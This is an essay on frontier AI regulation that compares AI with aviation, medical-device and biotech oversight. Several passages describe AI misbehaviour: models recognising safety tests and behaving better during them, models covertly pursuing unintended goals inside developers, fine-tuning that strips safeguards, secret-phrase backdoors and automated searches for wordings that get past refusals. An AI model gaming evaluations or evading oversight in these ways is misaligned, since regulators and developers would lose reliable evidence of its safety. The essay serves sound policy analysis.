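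Whether a slow review schedule does harm depends on how much a regulator could learn, or how much the product could change, between reviews. McCray and colleagues suggest, for example, that reviewing air quality standards less often than every five years might be adequate because the science changes slowly.

### Seven weeks in the lead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

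Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even if it is within the margin of error, so some of these leads are shorter than they would be under a stricter test. The new leader can also come from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 overtook its o1-mini. A model that scores slightly higher on general ability may pose no new danger. A regulator would not need to rewrite anything every seven weeks, but a law that refers to "the most advanced models", as the EU AI Act does, refers to a different model roughly that often.

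Companies release models more often than the leader changes. Epoch AI's data include at least 28 occasions between July 2025 and June 2026 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI or Meta released a model, though some of these models were small.

METR measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of a little over four months, using a stricter threshold of 80 per cent success.

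### A rule tied to a moving number

Suppose a law covers any model that can complete tasks of eight hours, and that the best models have just reached that length. Assume also that the length doubles every four months without slowing and that nobody amends the law for 18 months. The growth over that period is

2^(18/4) = 2^4.5 ≈ 23.

The best models could then complete tasks of about 180 hours, more than a month of full-time work. The law would still cover them, but it would also cover every cheap model that had since become able to complete eight-hour tasks. If the regulator had also based its safety tests on eight-hour tasks, those tests would show little about what the best models could do.

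The factor depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. It is only about 6 if the doubling time is seven months, roughly METR's figure for 2019 to 2025, and about 70 if it is 89 days. If the law stayed the same for two and a half years, the FAA's median time for a significant rule, even a four-month doubling time would give a factor of about 180.

None of these is reliable as a forecast, because the trend has already changed speed once. Epoch AI found that the leading score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, so extrapolating the earlier trend would have underestimated progress. Today's trend could slow if money or computing power runs short, or if developers pause more often. METR also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks, and the example goes far beyond that.

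How far a threshold falls behind also depends on the measure. Since September 2024 the index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. A threshold set at the top of the index would therefore be 21 points behind after 18 months. That sounds much less alarming than a factor of 23, although both describe the progress of much the same models. The calculation shows that a fixed number goes out of date quickly, but because neither points nor hours measure harm, it does not show that AI becomes 23 times more dangerous.

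A rule that states an outcome avoids most of this problem. If a law forbids releasing a model that would give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, it applies equally to a model that can work for eight hours and one that can work for 180. The regulator still has to update the tests, but it can do that through technical standards, without going through the legislature.

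In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes using a threshold of computing power to determine which models must undergo testing. The government could then block a model whose risks in four areas were unacceptable: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other dangers. These four risks would mostly remain relevant after the threshold went out of date. Amodei worries that current policy is at least a year behind the technology. With a doubling time of four months, a year's delay means eightfold growth.

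Outcome rules can also become outdated as use grows. If a rule tolerates one serious failure per billion requests and people make ten times as many requests, the public should expect ten times as many failures, even if the system still complies. Airline regulators have the same problem, but air traffic does not grow tenfold in a year or two. For AI, it would be safer to limit the total expected harm or to tighten the permitted failure rate as use increases.

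### Several reviews at once

An agency that reviews every release needs enough staff for all the reviews that overlap. Suppose there are 36 releases a year, somewhat more than the 28 in Epoch AI's data, and that each review takes 30 days. The average number under way is the number of releases per year multiplied by the length of a review in years:

36 × 30/365 ≈ 3.

If five specialists work full-time on each review until it ends, the agency needs about 15 specialists. Five is an assumption, and if a review needs ten, the figures in the last column double.

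| Length of review | Average number under way | Specialists needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 | 15 |
| 60 days | 6 | 30 |
| 90 days | 9 | 44 |
| 180 days | 18 | 89 |
| 1 year | 36 | 180 |
| 4 years, as for a changed aircraft | 144 | 720 |

Staffing needs rise in proportion to the length of the review because each team stays occupied for longer. A review delayed only by a wait for computing time would add less to staffing needs, since the team could work on something else.

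Even the figure in the last row is well below the more than 1,300 people in the FAA's certification service. A wealthy government could pay for thorough reviews if it could recruit the specialists. Delay is a more serious obstacle. A model that spent a year in review would usually come out after several others had overtaken it. But if every developer had to wait equally long, models would still take the lead in the same order, and customers would get each one later. The delay would hurt American developers mainly if foreign rivals did not face it. Chinese firms such as Moonshot and Z.ai already publish the weights of models that are not very far behind on Epoch AI's index.

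The number of reviews under way at once would also sometimes rise well above the average. Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI each released a model between 2 and 23 April 2026. If each model had undergone a 30-day review ending on its release date, all five reviews would have overlapped for about nine days in late March and early April. Even if 36 releases a year came at random times, six or more reviews would be under way about 8 per cent of the time. An agency with staff for exactly three reviews would then have to delay some or make them less thorough.

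These figures cover only new models, but developers also adjust existing ones, change their safeguards and connect them to new software. If five developers each made one such change a week and every change needed a 30-day review, the agency would have about 21 reviews under way at once. It would need more than 100 specialists, who would spend most of their time on changes that hardly mattered.

### Reviewing the change instead of the whole aircraft

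Aviation regulators have long had this problem because manufacturers constantly modify approved designs. The FAA handles it with the changed-product rule, section 21.101 of its regulations (eCFR, *Designation of applicable regulations*). A company that wants to change a certified design must show that the change, and the areas it affects, meet the rules in force when the company applies. It does not have to recertify the whole product, because the rule's purpose is to evaluate the change and its effects, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013).

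The company may use older rules if the FAA finds that the change is not significant. It may also use them for an area affected by the change if meeting the current rule would be impractical or would add little to safety. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. One example in FAA guidance is replacing separate mechanical cockpit instruments with integrated electronic displays. When a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate substantially the whole aircraft again, eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires the company to apply for a new certificate.

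The FAA adopted this version of the rule in 2000 because manufacturers were producing fewer entirely new designs and more repeated modifications of old ones, as the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* describes. Small changes had accumulated into large differences. The Boeing 717 of 1999, for example, shares a type certificate with the Douglas DC-9 of 1965. Officials must now judge each change together with all relevant earlier changes, so that a manufacturer cannot avoid current standards by redesigning an aircraft a little at a time.

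The main danger is that an old approval outlasts the reasons for it. Engineers who study a change may never look at a system that seems unaffected, and the exceptions give manufacturers a financial reason to describe their changes as modest. The FAA certified the 737 MAX as a change to a 1967 design, and Congress later told the agency to re-examine its rule for approving such changes. The FAA took more than three years to set up a committee, in April 2024. When the committee completed the FAA's *CPR ARC Phase 2 Addendum* (2026) in July 2026, it was still at work and the FAA had not yet changed the rule.

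### Approving future changes in advance

The FDA uses a different method for medical devices that contain AI. Normally a manufacturer must make a new submission before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. That rule suits a pacemaker better than a program that reads X-rays, which the manufacturer may want to retrain whenever hospitals supply more images. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews planned changes in advance, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new submission. The agency proposed these plans in April 2019, Congress wrote them into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later.

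The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan lists the specific changes the company expects to make, such as retraining the program on images from another brand of scanner. It also includes a protocol for which data the company will use, how it will retrain and test the program, what score a new version must reach, and how it will distribute the update. An impact assessment explains the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without asking again, as long as each new version passes its tests. A change outside the plan generally needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

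One early example was Caption Guidance, a program that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it with such a plan in February 2020, before Congress had written the method into law. There is still little public evidence on whether devices that change under these plans still perform as well as their makers promised.

The 2022 law protects against gradual decline. Most medical devices reach the market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an earlier device. Under the law, a company may make that comparison only with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one later modified under a plan. The same principle would help with AI models. Suppose a rule lets each update score up to two points worse on a safety test than the version before it. After ten updates, the model could be 20 points worse even though every update passed. If the rule instead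 compares each update with the version the regulator tested, the total decline cannot exceed two points.

### Updates, tools and fine-tuning

The changed-product rule is hard to apply to new versions of a model. An aircraft manufacturer can often show that a new galley has no effect on the rudder. But further training may alter weights throughout a model's network, so a developer that improves the model's programming skills cannot assume that its honesty or knowledge of pathogens is unchanged. In practice the whole model is an affected area, and the exception that saves aircraft manufacturers work would rarely apply.

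The part of the aviation rule about assumptions applies much better to AI. If a regulator approved a model because it could not carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and the new version can, the approval should no longer stand, however similar the two versions look. This works only if the regulator has recorded which findings its approval depends on and someone repeats the relevant tests.

A change control plan would suit a routine update, such as retraining a model that too often refuses harmless medical questions. The developer could commit in advance to a set of tests for dangerous abilities and a limit on how far the results may change. A new flagship model should have a full review, because developers train it to gain abilities they cannot fully predict and so could not honestly list the changes they expect.

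A developer can give a model new tools without changing the model itself. A chatbot that can describe how to break into a server becomes much more dangerous if its developer gives it a command line and an internet connection. Under a rule that covered only changes to the weights, the developer would not have to report anything. The change would count under the test about assumptions, because the original reviewers had assumed that a person would have to carry out each step. Reviewers could then concentrate on what the model does with the tools, without repeating every test of its conversation.

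A plan made in advance could sort tools by what they let the model do. Once the model had passed tests for malicious instructions hidden in web pages, the developer might add tools that only read such pages. A tool that spends money, sends messages or runs code on other people's computers would need a new review. The FDA ties its plans to a device's intended use, but a general-purpose model has no such limit, so the limit would have to come from its tool permissions.

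Customers add many of the tools themselves. In aviation, a company other than the manufacturer can modify an aircraft under a supplemental type certificate, but it must first show that the modification complies with airworthiness requirements. It would be unreasonable to ask the same of every small business that connects a chatbot to its calendar. The chatbot's developer could instead restrict what any customer's tool may do and submit those restrictions for approval.

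Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model a little more for a particular purpose, shows why regulators should not judge a change by its size. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on only ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They also found that harmless training data could weaken safeguards, though to a lesser extent. A version of the changed-product rule that treated small amounts of training as insignificant would not have required a review of either change.

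A change control plan handles this fairly well while the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer can run the same automated safety tests after each customer's fine-tuning and refuse to operate any version that fails. The tests might miss a model that someone has trained to misbehave only when given a secret phrase, so the developer would also need to monitor use.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune a copy privately, and nobody will apply for approval of the change. Before such a model is released, reviewers should therefore assume that someone will remove its safeguards, and they should test a version without them.

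## How frontier AI differs from aircraft and organisms

Reviewers of a published AI model have to assume that someone will copy it for free and remove its safeguards. Aircraft inspectors don't have to make a comparable assumption about a plane, yet many proposals for regulating AI start from aviation.

### The case for an aviation-style regulator

Amodei argues for an FAA-style agency by comparing AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated.

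Amodei did not always favour such an agency. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. He had seen the same problem in Anthropic's own safety policy. When a company sets rigid requirements for future models, he says, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95 per cent of the work, while some of the biggest risks are left out. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first. By June 2026 he thought that the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview had shown the danger was real, and that biological risks might soon follow.

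Alongside his essay, Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed plan, the *Advanced AI Framework*. It covers companies that develop models using more than 10^25 training operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would have to hire an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the company's own risk assessment. Under one of the plan's enforcement options, an agency could stop a developer from releasing more models until it corrected a violation. In extreme cases, the agency could also restrict models already in use.

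*Certified Safe* (2024), an earlier plan based on the FAA's type certificate, argues that aircraft and AI models go through similar stages. Engineers design a product, spend heavily on a prototype, test it, release it and monitor it. Under this plan, a developer would need permission before training a model. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on requirements and the tests for each, and the developer could release the model only if it passed. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials could examine each model closely.

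The stages are similar. But a test may reveal much less about a model than about an aircraft, and an order to withdraw a product works differently when the product is a computer file.

| Property | Airliner | Engineered organism | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Engineers estimate it from parts and service records | Laboratories can measure survival and infection, but less reliably outdoors | No accepted estimate for open-ended use |
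| Conditions of use | A flight manual sets limits | Permits can limit use to a laboratory, field or clinic | Almost any task a user can describe |
| Behaviour in tests | Same as in service | Same organism, but a different environment | May differ if the model recognises the test |
| Who is at risk before release | Test crew and people below | Laboratory staff, and the public after an escape | Anyone whose computers the model can reach |
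| Withdrawal | The regulator can ground the fleet | Hard once the organism reproduces outdoors | Easy on the developer's servers, impossible once others hold copies |
| Worst plausible accident | Hundreds of deaths | A pandemic | Disputed, but possibly a global catastrophe |

### Failure rates and deliberate attacks

Aviation's one-in-a-billion target relies on parts with known failure rates, which a language model does not have. A model's failures depend heavily on what people type. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to the layout of harmful requests made leading models switch between refusing and obeying 5 to 20 per cent of the time. A model could therefore pass a standard set of questions and fail the same questions in another format. This weakens technical standards in particular, since an accepted test is useful only if it predicts how a model behaves outside the test.

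Levy and Perl think regulators can still borrow aviation's method. A public authority would first set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to. The statistical tool they favour would then check whether the system meets that limit, without access to the system's internal workings. They demonstrate this on an automatic braking system. Officials would have to say publicly how much risk they accept, and anyone could repeat the test against the same number.

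However, the method treats failures as random and does not cover deliberate attacks. Suppose one wording in a million gets a model to help someone build a weapon. An examiner who tries 100,000 random wordings has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no problem. An attacker who uses software to try five million has a more than 99 per cent chance of finding a wording that works.

Aviation regulators separate accidents from attacks. The one-in-a-billion target applies to accidental failures, while airports and airlines guard against hijackers with passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors. An AI regulator could likewise set maximum failure rates for ordinary mistakes in well-defined uses, and judge resistance to misuse by how long a team of experts takes to defeat the safeguards.

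### No fixed conditions of use

An airliner's flight manual limits its weight, speed and altitude, and the manufacturer has to show only that the aircraft is safe within those limits. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable limits on its use. In one day, the same model may help a nurse, write code for a power company and talk to a lonely teenager. *New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws lessons for AI from British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions. It warns that assurances about an AI system in one setting may reveal little about how it will work in another. This makes a type certificate less useful for AI, because an official would have to approve uses that nobody had tested or impose limits that the developer could not enforce.

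Biotechnology regulators have also had trouble with limits on use. In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink, a maize engineered to produce an insecticidal protein, for animal feed but not for human food, because it could not rule out allergic reactions. Two years later campaigners found traces of StarLink in taco shells. Food companies recalled about 300 products, although farmers had planted StarLink on less than 1 per cent of American maize land. The limit depended on thousands of farmers and grain handlers keeping StarLink apart from other maize.

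A regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by checking a model only for certain dangers. It would not need to certify that the model does anything well, such as giving tax advice. Anthropic's framework takes this approach, covering only the four risks in Amodei's proposal.

Someone still has to choose which dangers the rules should cover. *Certified Safe* calls the difficulty of demonstrating safety perhaps the most troubling problem for its plan. It cites *An FDA for AI?*, a 2024 paper by Carson Ezell and the FDA historian Daniel Carpenter, on how hard it is to write a complete list of requirements for such new risks. Amodei's experience with Anthropic's list supports that concern. Anthropic says the four risks may need to change, but it proposes an annual review only of which developers the law covers.

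### Models that recognise a test

A wing bends the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model sometimes wrote during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. This makes both approval before release and audits less reliable, because they depend on test results.

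More testing may not help much if dangerous models can recognise the tests. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, safe models always pass, and a test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones. A model that passes then has about a 1.1 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a second, independent test cuts this to 0.1 per cent. If half of the dangerous models recognise every test and behave well, and each test still catches 90 per cent of the other half, the chance is 5.8 per cent after one test and 5.3 per cent after two. Further tests of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

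Car regulators faced a similar problem in 2015, when Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised laboratory emissions tests and fully ran the pollution controls only during those tests. Researchers had discovered the high emissions by measuring exhaust on the road, and the European Union began requiring road tests for new models in 2017. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to examine samples of real use and build tests from tasks people have given the model. Davies and Smakman also recommend monitoring after release, although they found some sectors had not done it particularly well and needed more resources.

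Volkswagen's cars polluted on every journey, so a few road tests were enough to reveal the problem. An AI model may get a real opportunity to do serious damage only once in millions of tasks, so monitoring could easily miss the behaviour that matters most. Volkswagen's engineers also wrote the deceptive software on purpose, and prosecutors could charge those responsible, whereas a model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the developer intending it.

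### Use inside the developer

AI companies use their most advanced models internally before releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicts that developers may increasingly keep such models to themselves. AI that can do AI research relieves a developer's worst labour shortage, and not selling it can give the developer an advantage over its rivals. The paper warns that a model covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend could help build its own successors, and that a company could gain enormous economic or political power before anyone outside noticed.

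A rule that applies only at release would not prevent either outcome. *Certified Safe* adds that a company might secretly use an unapproved model in-house, or get one model approved and then run a different one. A foreign government could also steal a model awaiting approval. These are among its reasons for requiring security measures and official permission before training starts.

Anthropic's framework would require a public risk report at least every six months, covering internal models if they are substantially riskier than the public ones. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it nearly triples in six months. Anthropic accepts that developers may need to report more often if progress speeds up.

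American biotechnology law is a better precedent here than aviation law. As Stix and colleagues describe, a laboratory needs a certificate from the health department merely to possess Ebola virus or certain other dangerous agents. It must submit plans for security, biosafety and incident response, and undergo a security risk assessment by the Attorney General. These rules apply whether or not the laboratory intends to sell anything. The EPA also limits the scale of early trials. A company that wants to try a new chemical with a few customers must state the maximum quantity it will make and the maximum number of people it will expose.

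An AI law on this pattern could require a license to possess the most dangerous models, and limit how many copies a company may run and which tools those copies may use. Stix and colleagues make a milder recommendation, that each company write rules on who may use its internal models and appoint a board, preferably of outsiders, to decide whether to use each model. They say they focus on companies because their work is limited in scope, not because they judge companies to be the best place to intervene.

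Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover a developer that uses a coding agent to improve its training software. A licence to possess a model largely avoids that question because it depends on what the model can do, not how the company uses it. But there is no test for a model's dangerous capabilities comparable to the routine laboratory test for Ebola virus.

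### Copies and organisms that spread

The FAA could ground the 737 MAX because every airliner has a registration number and needs runways, fuel and mechanics. The government could get Claude Fable 5 withdrawn even faster while it ran on Anthropic's servers, but nobody can recall published weights. Each copy works as well as the original and costs almost nothing to make, and the developer cannot know who has one. Once weights were published, an order like an airworthiness directive would affect only the people who chose to obey it. A thief who copied the weights would be just as hard to stop.

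In this respect AI is closer to biotechnology than to aviation, because organisms also multiply and cross borders. But biologists' weakened bacteria would probably have died out after an escape, while a stolen model can sit on a disk indefinitely. The model does nothing until someone runs it, though, and large models need expensive chips, so more people can keep a copy than can run thousands of copies at once.

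*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with genetic engineering, nuclear technology, encryption and the internet. Vermeer notes that researchers in both AI and genetic engineering often raise the alarm about their own field. But genetic engineers nearly always work with physical things, such as cell cultures or patients, which existing laws cover. Genetic engineers also broadly agreed that the risks were real, even when they disagreed about what to do, while AI researchers had no such consensus.

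Vermeer treats genetic engineering as a technology without military uses, which he says describes the period of the Asilomar meeting. He deliberately leaves out synthetic biology and biological weapons, which makes biology look less like AI than it now is. Since researchers rebuilt horsepox from mail-order DNA, biologists have also had to worry that knowledge and digital files could help someone make a weapon.

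Vermeer draws his main warning about copying from the history of encryption. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption for decades, but determined users got it anyway, and there is some evidence that American software companies lost customers to foreign rivals. Some products included weak encryption to satisfy the export rules, and researchers were still finding security flaws linked to it in 2023. Vermeer therefore advises policymakers to be wary of any rule that depends substantially on controlling copies of software or model weights.

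The comparison with encryption is less convincing for an unpublished model. A programmer can write strong encryption from a textbook, while only a few companies can train a frontier model. A rule can therefore prevent the first copy from getting out, even if it can do little about later ones. This works only while training stays expensive. Vermeer thinks that if people could build dangerous models on ordinary computers, governments might do better to help trusted scientific bodies develop shared norms, as they did in genetic engineering.

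Norms have failed in biology too. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, in violation of Chinese rules, and some researchers who knew about the work had not stopped it. Vermeer points out that even many of the people who signed a 2023 call for an AI pause ignored it. Norms would probably be least effective if dangerous models became cheap to build, because many of the people building them would have no professional reputation or research grant to lose.

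### Harms too large to learn from by accident

Aviation and drug regulation both improved after disasters that were terrible but limited. *Certified Safe* describes how a toxic liquid medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937 and Congress responded the next year by requiring evidence that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress strengthened the law again. An AI-assisted pandemic might leave no chance to improve the rules afterward, so this difference weakens accident investigation more than it weakens any other mechanism.

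The regulator would need to learn from near misses, and Anthropic's framework covers only some of them. It would require a developer to report the theft of a covered model's weights even if nobody was hurt, which is stricter than California's law. But like California's law, it would require a report on loss of control only if someone died or was injured.

The biologists of the 1970s are a more useful model than accident investigators, because they wrote containment rules before any known disaster. They could also test one of their worst fears on mice in a sealed laboratory. AI developers need equally secure places for dangerous tests, and the Hugging Face attack showed that OpenAI lacked one.

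Amodei limits his comparison with aviation to AI at its present stage. He writes that the most powerful systems may, perhaps relatively soon, look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", which threaten humanity as a whole, and that more aggressive regulation might then be necessary. His example is a severe biological risk, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. But he does not want Congress to write those stricter rules yet, because they are hard to design now, just as the rules he currently supports were in 2024.

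He expects AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two if current trends continue, and says Congress can take several years to act. If he is right about both, a law written after the danger becomes clear could arrive too late. But he also has a good reason to be cautious, because governments control nuclear materials with strict secrecy and great state power, and he fears that a government with powerful AI could use it to escape democratic control. Congress could reduce both risks by deciding now what evidence would justify stricter powers and how long those powers could last.

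The nuclear comparison also has practical limits. Vermeer explains that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons focused on uranium, plutonium, weapons tests and missiles because governments could monitor physical things better than knowledge. The closest equivalent for AI is the specialised chips needed for training. Inspectors might be able to count large collections of chips, but people can move a trained model elsewhere, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it.

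### Capture and competition

Critics of licensing often expect the largest developers to capture the regulator and use it to keep out smaller rivals. They have some reason to be suspicious when the head of a leading developer proposes the rules. *Certified Safe* accepts that approval could be too expensive for small or new companies, which may need subsidies.

Anthropic's thresholds partly address this concern, because they would exempt a start-up below both the revenue and the research-spending limits, however large its models. But companies can also capture a regulator without excluding anyone, if it gradually adopts their view of risks, as the FAA's managers arguably did with the MAX's rudder cable.

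One of Anthropic's optional safeguards could make this kind of capture worse. It would prevent the agency from blocking a model based on the agency's own assessment of the danger. The agency could act only if the developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, or if the evaluation was missing, unqualified or rushed. Officials who distrusted a competent but favourable evaluation could not stop the model, whereas the FAA could ground the MAX because two crashes looked alike. But officials can abuse a broad power, and the unexplained export controls of June 2026 are a good argument for some limit. Another of Anthropic's options seems a better compromise. It would let the agency act immediately against an imminent catastrophe, but the order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

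Anthropic also recognises that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign good ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. This would reduce the control that makes company-paid audits suspect.

Davies and Smakman found that mature regulators work among other independent institutions that can hold them to account, as the NTSB does for the FAA. They also warn against giving a safety regulator a second duty to promote innovation or competitiveness, because they found that this can compromise safety without much benefit to the public. After a ValuJet crash killed 110 people in 1996, Congress made safety the FAA's highest priority and removed wording that required the agency to promote the industry.

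Vermeer, by contrast, thinks the encryption controls failed partly because they set national security against economic strength, and he wants AI rules to avoid that conflict. The two views are easier to reconcile if different institutions act on them. Congress can weigh the economic cost when it decides what the law covers, and the agency can then concentrate on safety.

Some critics would rely more on competition, because customers can leave a developer whose models are unreliable. This pressure helped in aviation, where the passengers who might die in a crash also bought the tickets. It would do much less to prevent an AI-assisted biological attack, because most of the victims would not be the developer's customers and could not protect themselves by choosing a safer product.

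### Liability and existing law

Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely. By default, he would apply existing law to AI in each industry, so a hospital's use of AI would fall under health law and a bank's under financial law. This is an advantage for a general-purpose technology, because regulators who know hospitals are more likely than a central AI agency to notice a dangerous use there. Davies and Smakman also value existing British law, but want new powers and more resources to coordinate it. They suggest an ombudsman who could help people with complaints and tell regulators what those complaints reveal.

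Another advantage of liability is that Congress would not need to predict every danger, because a company that expects to pay for whatever harm it causes has a reason to look for risks that no official has listed. Industry would also have no single licensing office to capture.

But Lorica concedes that courts may struggle to separate a fault in the model from a mistake by the business using it. Insurers would also find it hard to price a risk with so little history. The incentive is weakest for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a developer with $50 billion in assets and insurance caused $500 billion of damage, it would pay at most a tenth of the cost, so the expected penalty would be too small to make it careful enough. The nuclear industry had this problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not fully cover a severe reactor accident. In 1957 Congress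 limited the operators' liability and promised government money above what private insurance would pay.

For private testing, Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that began testing electrical products for fire insurers in the 1890s. Insurers want honest tests because they have to pay for fires, so this arrangement avoids some of the conflict of interest that arises when a developer pays its own examiner. It requires insurers who are willing to cover the risk, and a product that fails often enough in the laboratory for engineers to learn why.

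Lawsuits and official approval can work together. Boeing compensated the families of people who died on the MAX even though the FAA had certified it. Under Anthropic's framework, an AI developer that complied with the federal rules would likewise get no immunity from state liability law.
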